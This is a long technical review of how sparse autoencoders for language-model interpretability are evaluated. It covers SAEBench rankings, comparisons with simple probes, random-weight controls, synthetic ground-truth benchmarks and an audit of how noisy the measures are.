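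On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40 and a width of 65,536, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% against 72%) but had a much lower absorption score (0.05 against 0.49). It also needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. A meta-SAE trained on decoder directions, as in Leask and colleagues' work on composite latents, explained 42% of the variance in a Matryoshka dictionary and 55% in a BatchTopK dictionary of the same size, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared fewer components. The main practical drawback was that training took about 50% longer.

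Smaller experiments in the same paper varied how strongly the nesting applied. When the team gave less weight to the small groups, the model's loss with reconstructions improved to BatchTopK's level, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three groups instead of five had the same effect. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly but hurt both loss recovered and automated interpretability. Because these comparisons change one setting within one design, they give cleaner evidence that an SAE can gain on the frontier by giving up general latents than comparing different designs does.

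### The frontier's ranking and the others

For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, *SAEBench* reports this order on the frontier, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing, ReLU. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, the first five are close together, and p-annealing and ReLU are worse.

Anyone choosing from the frontier at low L0 would therefore pick BatchTopK and rank Matryoshka fifth. But Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and one-latent probing) at an L0 of about 40 to 200. The team estimated its lead on absorption and SCR at 30% to 40%. Its lead on probing was slight at most, and the team's *SAEBench* web page describes it as "near best" there. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka often had no advantage.

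The five wins are not fully independent. Matryoshka training is designed to prevent absorption, so a low absorption score shows mainly that it worked as intended. Probing, SCR and TPP give higher scores to an SAE that represents a broad concept, such as gender, profession or product type, in one or a few latents, as an SAE without absorption should. RAVEL adds the most independent evidence because it measures changes in the language model's answers. Two of the four researchers who developed Matryoshka SAEs also worked on the benchmark, although SCR and TPP were public a few weeks before the first post about Matryoshka SAEs.

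As with Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings conflicted for P-annealing and Gated SAEs. P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption but a lower loss-recovered score. So the frontier can rank two designs in the opposite order from a task-based measure, even when neither was designed to do well on that measure.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. SAEs based on matching pursuit, an older method that picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These results make it less likely that Matryoshka's lead comes from a quirk of SCR or TPP. However, the synthetic features include many parent-child pairs, which suits Matryoshka SAEs because they are designed for hierarchies.

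### Where the frontier was right

Of the seven designs in SAEBench, the standard ReLU SAE had the worst loss recovered on the frontier, and it also scored worst on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Researchers who switched from ReLU to TopK or JumpReLU because of frontier plots therefore generally got SAEs that were better on the other measures too.

There were exceptions. ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest on one-latent probing, and ReLU was about as good as the others at unlearning.

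The frontier was much less useful for choosing among the newer designs. The team found TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing SAEs hard to tell apart on most of the other measures. Results from Anthropic's prediction tests had already suggested something similar. So small gaps on the frontier mostly didn't carry over to other measures, although a large one did.

The March 2025 update to *SAEBench* withdrew a far more damaging result. The December 2024 release had reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU ones, and that the field had "significantly worsened feature absorption" by optimising for the frontier, which would have been a clear case of Goodhart's law. But many latents in those ReLU SAEs never fired, and when the team improved its training method, ReLU had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the dead latents had caused the earlier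 result. An SAE with many dead latents has fewer specific latents that could absorb a general one, much as a narrower SAE would.

### Width and L0

The best width for an SAE also depended on the measure. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. The same trends continued in the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU and have up to a million latents, and TPP also got worse there.

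| Measure | Wider dictionary, most designs | Where scores were best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | high L0 |
| Automated interpretability | better | low L0 |
| Absorption | worse | high L0 |
| SCR | worse | L0 of 20 to 200 |
| TPP | worse | L0 above 400 |
| One-latent probing | little change | usually moderate L0 |

A wider SAE often scores worse than a narrower one on absorption and SCR, which Gao and colleagues didn't include in their tests of width. The wider SAE would look better on a frontier plot, because it reconstructs better at the same L0, and a person who reads descriptions of individual latents would also prefer it. But a person who wants to remove gender from a classifier by ablating 20 latents might do better with the narrower one.

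The team attributes the decline to feature splitting. If a wider SAE has separate latents for many kinds of female names and pronouns, 20 of them hold a smaller part of the concept. The decline might also occur simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so the team varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. Most designs other than Matryoshka still got worse with width, except ReLU, which improved from a very low score. The comparison held training data constant, so the widest SAEs had the fewest examples per latent, and some of the decline could reflect too little training.

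Low L0 made latents easier to describe, at least for GPT-4o-mini, while high L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. TPP and RAVEL scores kept improving at L0 values far above the range researchers normally use, which the team hadn't expected. They suspected that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, as in the colour-shape example, and that this makes the concepts harder to separate. But SCR, which closely resembles TPP, didn't show the same improvement at high L0, so mixed latents can't be the whole explanation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later argued on other grounds that common SAEs are too sparse.

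SAEBench recommended an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. It also advised anyone testing a new design to train SAEs across an L0 range of about 20 to 200 and compare them with baselines trained the same way, so that a difference in sparsity isn't mistaken for an improvement in design.

### How far the results reach

Almost all of the main findings come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, the designs compared on reconstruction much as they did in Gemma, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared, and results for TPP, probing and absorption also differed substantially. The team thought the smaller model probably represents professions, demographics and spelling too weakly for these tests to work. The team didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, since no SAE can isolate a concept the model lacks. Matryoshka's lead was also largest at 65,000 latents, and small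 or absent in narrower SAEs.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reported a second null result, on board-game tests. Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over ReLU, p-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs, and some disadvantage at high L0. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already large by comparison. The properties tested, such as "there is a knight on f3", may also have less hierarchy for Matryoshka training to protect.

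The supervised tests cover few concepts. The absorption test uses only first letters, SCR uses eight pairs of classes, and probing uses 35 tasks from five datasets. Together they leave many latents untested in an SAE with 65,000. The unlearning test depends on a single set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others for the test to detect forgetting.

Probing scores varied little across SAE designs, widths and sparsities. They did separate SAEs from a much worse baseline, since every SAE beat a classifier that used a single entry of the activation vector and was right 65% of the time.

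The team also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs from the trained model scored much better on probing and SCR and slightly better on automated interpretability, but the SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP. The team cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because TPP measures changes in the accuracy of probes, and probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy. The same TPP score can therefore mean different things for different models.

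The team declined to combine the eight measures into one score because the measures differ in scale and noise, and users have different needs. Any weights would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs that the suite was meant to reveal. The team considers a good position on the frontier necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. Matryoshka is consistent with that, since its reconstruction was only slightly worse than the best. An SAE with very poor reconstruction and excellent scores elsewhere would be evidence against this view, but the suite doesn't contain one.

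### Later use

Chanin (2026) calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard" in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, though his audit found that SCR and TPP failed several checks. Researchers who propose new designs now usually report some of SAEBench's measures alongside reconstruction.

Without a combined score, they have to decide which ones:

- *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes latents that can be negative as well as positive, used unlearning and SCR.
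- *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) chose five measures, two of them about reconstruction and the others probing, SCR and TPP.
- *Aligned Training* (2026) calls reconstruction quality "a proxy metric" and used SCR to test whether its latents were useful. On Pythia-160M, its SAEs beat the standard baseline at every level of sparsity.

Few designs lead on all eight measures, so a paper that reports only two or three may make its design look better overall than it is, even if every number is correct. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids most of this problem by listing seven scores and L0 for every SAE.

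Matryoshka training does well on the suite but doesn't solve every problem with SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that a second training run, or one at a different L0, will find the same ones.

Most published comparisons still use one training run per setting. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained each of its SAEs five times from different seeds and reported the spread as well as the average. In one setting, one-latent probing accuracy varied by about 0.004 between runs, and one component of the RAVEL score varied by about 0.02.

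## Do autoencoders with good scores beat simple baselines?

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so it can show which SAE is best at a task without showing whether a simpler method would do better. For example, someone who wants to detect harmful requests could train a linear probe directly on the activations, which takes much less compute than training an SAE. The sparsity-reconstruction frontier can't show which would work better, because a probe doesn't reconstruct activations. The frontier also doesn't measure which of two SAEs is more useful, since it compares only how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity.

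In 2025 and 2026, several teams compared SAEs with ordinary probes and with random controls. The probes usually outperformed the SAEs, and some of the random controls performed nearly as well as fully trained SAEs.

### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests SAEs on probing because researchers already use it and SAEs ought to help with it. If each latent represents one concept, a classifier that uses only a few relevant latents is less likely to fit coincidental patterns in its training data. This advantage should be largest when the data are poor.

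The team collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded the activation on the last token at layer 20. The SAE probes were k-sparse probes on Gemma Scope SAEs, using the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

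If you try enough SAEs and settings, one will beat the baselines on the test examples by luck. To avoid this, the team chose methods as a practitioner would have to, without seeing the test results. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on separate validation examples and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. A larger pool can have this effect, since an extra method may win the validation round by luck. The harder conditions didn't favour SAEs either:

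| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Distribution shift | eight datasets with altered test texts | often worse |

In the last two conditions, validation examples don't resemble the test, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

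A dataset about the phrase "living room" illustrates the failures under distribution shift. One latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this limit. The team tried discarding latents that a language model judged irrelevant on three datasets, and performance improved slightly on two of them, by 0.024 and 0.052. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from latents that were relevant but didn't generalise.

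### Gains that shrank against better baselines

An Anthropic note from October 2024 reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

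The baselines were still limited to the last token, however. The team therefore trained a probe that could also use the whole text:

score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + …

Here xₜ is the activation on token t, and the learned vector v measures the evidence for the concept on that token. The weights w add up to 1, and a second learned vector sets each token's share. When this baseline was included and both kinds of probe could use either one token or all of them, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The drop was only about half a dozen datasets, but it removed more than half of the apparent gain. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, by taking the maximum of each entry of the activation vector across tokens, but this method worked poorly in the later tests.

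SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, but logistic regression could find them too. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammar, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many sentences on which it disagreed with the label did contain errors, and a vote among three language models contradicted about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But their overall accuracy was about the same, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. The sentences that logistic regression picked out were also mostly mislabelled.

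An SAE latent for punctuation distinguished ChatGPT texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. This led the team to a flaw in the data, which was that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The team could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

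The study also compared eight designs from SAEBench's collection to test whether newer ones made better probes. Probes on 16 latents improved slightly with more recent designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers wrote that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks. They also called the paper's results substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

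Probing performance is also a proxy for SAE quality, as the team acknowledged. A linear probe can learn any direction in the activations, so even a dictionary of the model's true features might help it only slightly. An SAE that loses to a probe may therefore still have found real features, but people who need a classifier have no reason to train an SAE.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, obtained a similar result on a task that matters for safety. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) describes probes that detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

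To make the task hard, the team added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have been less likely to learn superficial cues. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half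 the gap.

Reconstruction was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions lost about 0.002 AUC on familiar examples but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar examples, and the average reconstruction error over ordinary text wouldn't reveal this.

The team offered several other explanations but couldn't choose between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAEs may have missed or blurred the relevant concepts. Or they may represent superficial cues as cleanly as the real ones, so that restricting a probe to a few latents doesn't help it pick the right ones.

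SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This also improved the linear probe's training data, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that they would give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for the time being. They wrote that their own result was disheartening but would not have been enough on its own to prompt this decision. They also cited the probing study and Farrell and colleagues' weak results on unlearning. On AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, even simple baselines had outperformed SAEs at steering a model. The few SAE successes with a clear baseline mostly came from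 narrow or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform baselines.

The team expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models, but thought the field had invested too heavily in them. It conceded that fundamental flaws are hard to tell from fixable ones. For researchers who continued to work on SAEs, it recommended much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more work on specific faults, and it named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

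The post's own example addressed the high-frequency latents that a low L0 can hide. The team added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. The resulting JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed slightly worse at the same L0 but had few latents that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens. Average interpretability, with each latent weighted by how often it fired, stayed the same or improved. An unweighted average barely reflects such a change, because it counts a latent that fires on every page the same as one that fires once in a million tokens.

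Google DeepMind didn't abandon SAEs altogether. It later released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public Gemma Scope collection.

### Language models with random weights

A random control can show whether a good score requires the thing that the score is supposed to measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this idea to the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions:

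- Two versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of them kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each token.
- Another had the weights with which Pythia began its training.
- A control kept the trained weights but received a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

The team then computed automated interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

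Text itself may explain the overlap. Any particular word is rare, so token embeddings may already be sparse sums of features. If an embedding x equals Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are feature directions, then a random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse list now multiplies a different set of directions, and an SAE can still find them. Latents from the random models fired on single words such as "small" or "tasks", and a description of such a latent can be accurate. The interpretability score is accurate for these latents, but it doesn't measure whether the model learned anything.

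Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Trained models also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The researchers therefore claimed only that average scores can't show whether SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Some task-based tests, such as the chess measures, also distinguish trained models from random ones.

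### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE in each of three controls. In the first, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In the second, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. In the third, they froze the encoder's weights and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

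The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

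On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the SAE with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88 (guessing scores 0.5). Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The controls are a useful warning, particularly about one-latent probing, where some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. But the claim that the controls match trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best control for each measure, and no single control did well on all of them. Across three sites in two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison had only three runs per SAE, so the lack of a significant difference in the rest doesn't show that the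 controls are as good.

The control with the best results is also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, so this control has room to learn. Its encoder also trains freely, and the encoder determines when latents fire, which the interpretability and probing tests examine. When the team froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

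Another weakness of RAVEL as a comparison is that half of the score is for preserving other facts, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. The scores were close mainly because neither the trained SAEs nor the controls could edit the model's answers.

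### Good reconstruction from few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how many true features SAEs recover in synthetic data. Their activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features in random directions, with an average of 20 features present in each activation. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. In the version of the data where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

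In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This second result is less bad than it sounds, because an SAE that found only the common features would already explain much of the variance. Under the frequencies the team used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. The shortfall still matters to anyone looking for a rare concept, and uneven frequencies can't explain the equal-frequency result. That result may exaggerate the problem for language models, however, because having 20 active latents in only 100 dimensions makes it easier to reconstruct activations from wrong directions.

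The team repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, the designs ranked as follows:

| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here reconstruction ranked the designs correctly but made each one look far better than it was. A BatchTopK SAE explained 80% of the variance, but its latents resembled the true features only loosely. The ranking conflicts with SynthSAEBench's own results, in which Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their first experiment, so the difference may come from how each team trained its SAEs. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its random controls were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

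Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three controls alongside it and report the gap on each measure. They presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test them on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks that begin with a known concept from tasks that should end with a new one. Training a probe for harmful intent requires already having the concept and labelled examples of it, while an SAE needs neither. An auditor could use an SAE to look for an unsuspected trait that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could use one to look for unknown predictors of a disease. On this view, SAEs can be valuable even if baselines beat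 them on every probing task. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* also values SAEs for discovering the concepts a model uses, and calls the recent turn against them an overcorrection.

DeepMind's experience with question marks supports this argument, because the team hadn't been looking for that cue and doubted that probes alone would have revealed it. The full stops in the ChatGPT texts support it less, because logistic regression also found that cue without anyone having named it in advance. So there are baselines for discovery, at least when the data come in two labelled groups. Kantamneni and colleagues conceded that SAEs have one advantage here, which is that a classifier gives a single direction that may mix several cues, while an SAE can separate them into latents that a person can examine one at a time.

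Random controls also matter when researchers use autoencoders to make discoveries. Latents from a random model can have convincing descriptions, so a description alone doesn't show that the trained model has learned the concept. A researcher who finds a suspicious latent has to confirm the finding another way. To confirm a flaw in a dataset, it can be enough to count how many texts end in a full stop. Confirming a concept inside the model takes an experiment on the model itself, such as ablating the latent and checking whether the model's answers change as the description predicts.

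## Are the task-based benchmarks themselves reliable?

The tests in SAEBench are proxy measures too. SCR, for example, checks whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue. An SAE could do well at this without having found the language model's features, just as it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing those features together. Task-based scores are also noisier than reconstruction error because they depend on small datasets, on classifiers trained for the test and sometimes on a random sample of latents, so chance can decide which SAE scores best.

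Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, examined both problems in a May 2026 audit. He argued that SAE designs improve through small comparisons, in which researchers keep whichever variant scores better and build on it. If the score is mostly noise, they will build on changes that didn't help and discard some that did.

### What a good measure should do

Chanin set five requirements:

1. On synthetic data with known features, SAEs that match those features better should score higher.
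2. The score should rise as an SAE trains.
3. Scoring the same SAE again should give nearly the same result.
4. Differences between SAEs should be much larger than a score's fluctuations from one training checkpoint to the next.
5. The ranking shouldn't depend on settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

He applied them to automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of k-sparse probing. The default version draws its tasks from five datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected and tunes each classifier by cross-validation, comparing several settings on held-out parts of the training data. The audit left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which measures one specific fault, not overall quality.

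### Scoring one autoencoder five times

The first test measured noise alone. Chanin ran each measure five times, with different random seeds, on a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE stayed the same, so any difference between runs came from the measure.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
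| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Default probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

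The last column gives the gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. This gap is about 3.93 standard deviations, which is √2 (because both scores are noisy) times 2.78 (the usual 95% threshold when the standard deviation is estimated from five runs).

TPP's 23% looks high partly because its average score is only 0.094. In absolute terms, TPP scores vary about as much as SCR scores with 500 latents. But two SAEs have to differ by 0.083 on TPP, nearly as large as the average score, before a single comparison is informative.

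RAVEL's overall score is stable across runs, although the two scores it averages are not. The standard deviation was 0.019 for the score on changing the targeted fact, 0.018 for the score on preserving other facts, and 0.001 for their average. In runs where edits changed the targeted fact more often, they must also have disturbed other facts more often, so the two variations cancelled out.

The pattern was similar on three other public SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B. For one Gemma SAE, all but one of the scores Chanin checked matched the published SAEBench scores to within 0.012, so a faulty copy of the benchmark is unlikely to explain his findings.

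These thresholds are too low for comparing designs because training the same design again produces a slightly different SAE. In one setting of *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the standard deviation between training runs was 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.009 for RAVEL's overall score. Multiplying these by Chanin's factor of 3.93, the smallest reliable gap between two training runs would be about 0.016 for sae-probes and 0.035 for RAVEL.

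### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, at an L0 of 50 or 100, and scored them at checkpoints. For all four SAEs, the scores for automated interpretability and both versions of probing rose during training, as did RAVEL's overall score.

As training continued, TPP rose when the test ablated ten latents or fewer, but fell for all four SAEs when it ablated 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting, from two ablated latents to 500, and for the Matryoshka SAEs at settings of 50 and above. With ten latents ablated, the SCR score of the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50 dropped by 0.065 per billion training tokens.

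Chanin concluded that a measure that falls steadily during training must be responding to something other than quality. That follows only if training improves the latents, which critics of the frontier dispute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had themselves shown in *Sparse but Wrong* that training can move an SAE away from the correct latents. Absorption might have a similar effect. If it grows as a BatchTopK SAE trains, a cue such as gender spreads over more latents, so ablating ten of them removes less of the cue and SCR should fall. With ten latents ablated, SCR fell only for the BatchTopK SAEs, which fits this explanation because Matryoshka training discourages absorption. But the audit didn't measure absorption, and absorption doesn't easily explain why SCR at 500 latents fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too.

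### Synthetic data with 16,384 known features

When the true features are known, it is easier to tell whether a low score comes from a flaw in the measure or in the SAE. *SynthSAEBench*, published in February 2026, provides synthetic activations for this purpose. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so the features must overlap. Each input contains 34 features on average.

The features are meant to resemble concepts in language more closely than those in earlier toy models. Most are rare, and a few are common. About two thirds belong to 128 family trees of parent and child features. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Features across the whole set also have weaker, random correlations. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because researchers expect language models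 to have more features than an SAE has latents.

The benchmark has two ground-truth scores:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests the decoder. It is the score that Song and colleagues used to compare two SAEs, with the true features in place of the second SAE's latents.
- The F1 score tests when latents fire. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its own, and averages the F1 of all these detectors.

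For most designs in Chanin's audit, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while MCC rose slightly or levelled off. At a higher L0, latents fire on more inputs that contain their feature but also on more inputs that don't.

*SynthSAEBench* compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each. Matryoshka matched the true features best on both ground-truth scores, while matching pursuit, the best design at reconstruction, did poorly on both. *Sparse but Wrong* found the same kind of conflict between reconstruction and matching the true features, but *SynthSAEBench* shows it in a larger and more varied setting, and between designs that researchers use.

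A further experiment suggested why matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations so well. The researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. Picking latents one at a time is more flexible than using an ordinary encoder, and this flexibility apparently let these SAEs use the accidental overlap between features to fit the activations with the wrong latents.

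The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974. SAEs therefore did worse than ordinary probes even when every feature was a linear direction, as SAEs assume. This weakens the defence that SAEs do badly on language models only because the models' features aren't linear directions.

Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the researchers changed the features' correlations, their frequency or the depth of their hierarchies. But when the researchers made the strength of each feature vary greatly, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty did best on MCC.

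Korznikov and colleagues got a conflicting ranking, with Matryoshka last, perhaps partly because their score matched each true feature to its nearest latent, which let several features share one latent. Training may matter more. *SynthSAEBench* added a term to the Matryoshka loss that revives unused latents separately in each nested group, and its Matryoshka SAEs did worse without that term, especially at low L0. But Korznikov and colleagues also found Matryoshka last at an L0 of 100, so too low an L0 can't fully explain its ranking. TopK, which they ranked first, wasn't among the five designs in the original comparison.

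### Benchmark scores and the true features

Chanin used this synthetic data for his third test. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR. He then calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by MCC. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

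| Measure | Latents used | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Probing did best. It also worked when the concept was a combination of features, such as "capital L or lowercase l", where the correlation reached 0.87 with 16 latents. However, its scores cluster near the top, so probing can identify a bad SAE but can't easily rank good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

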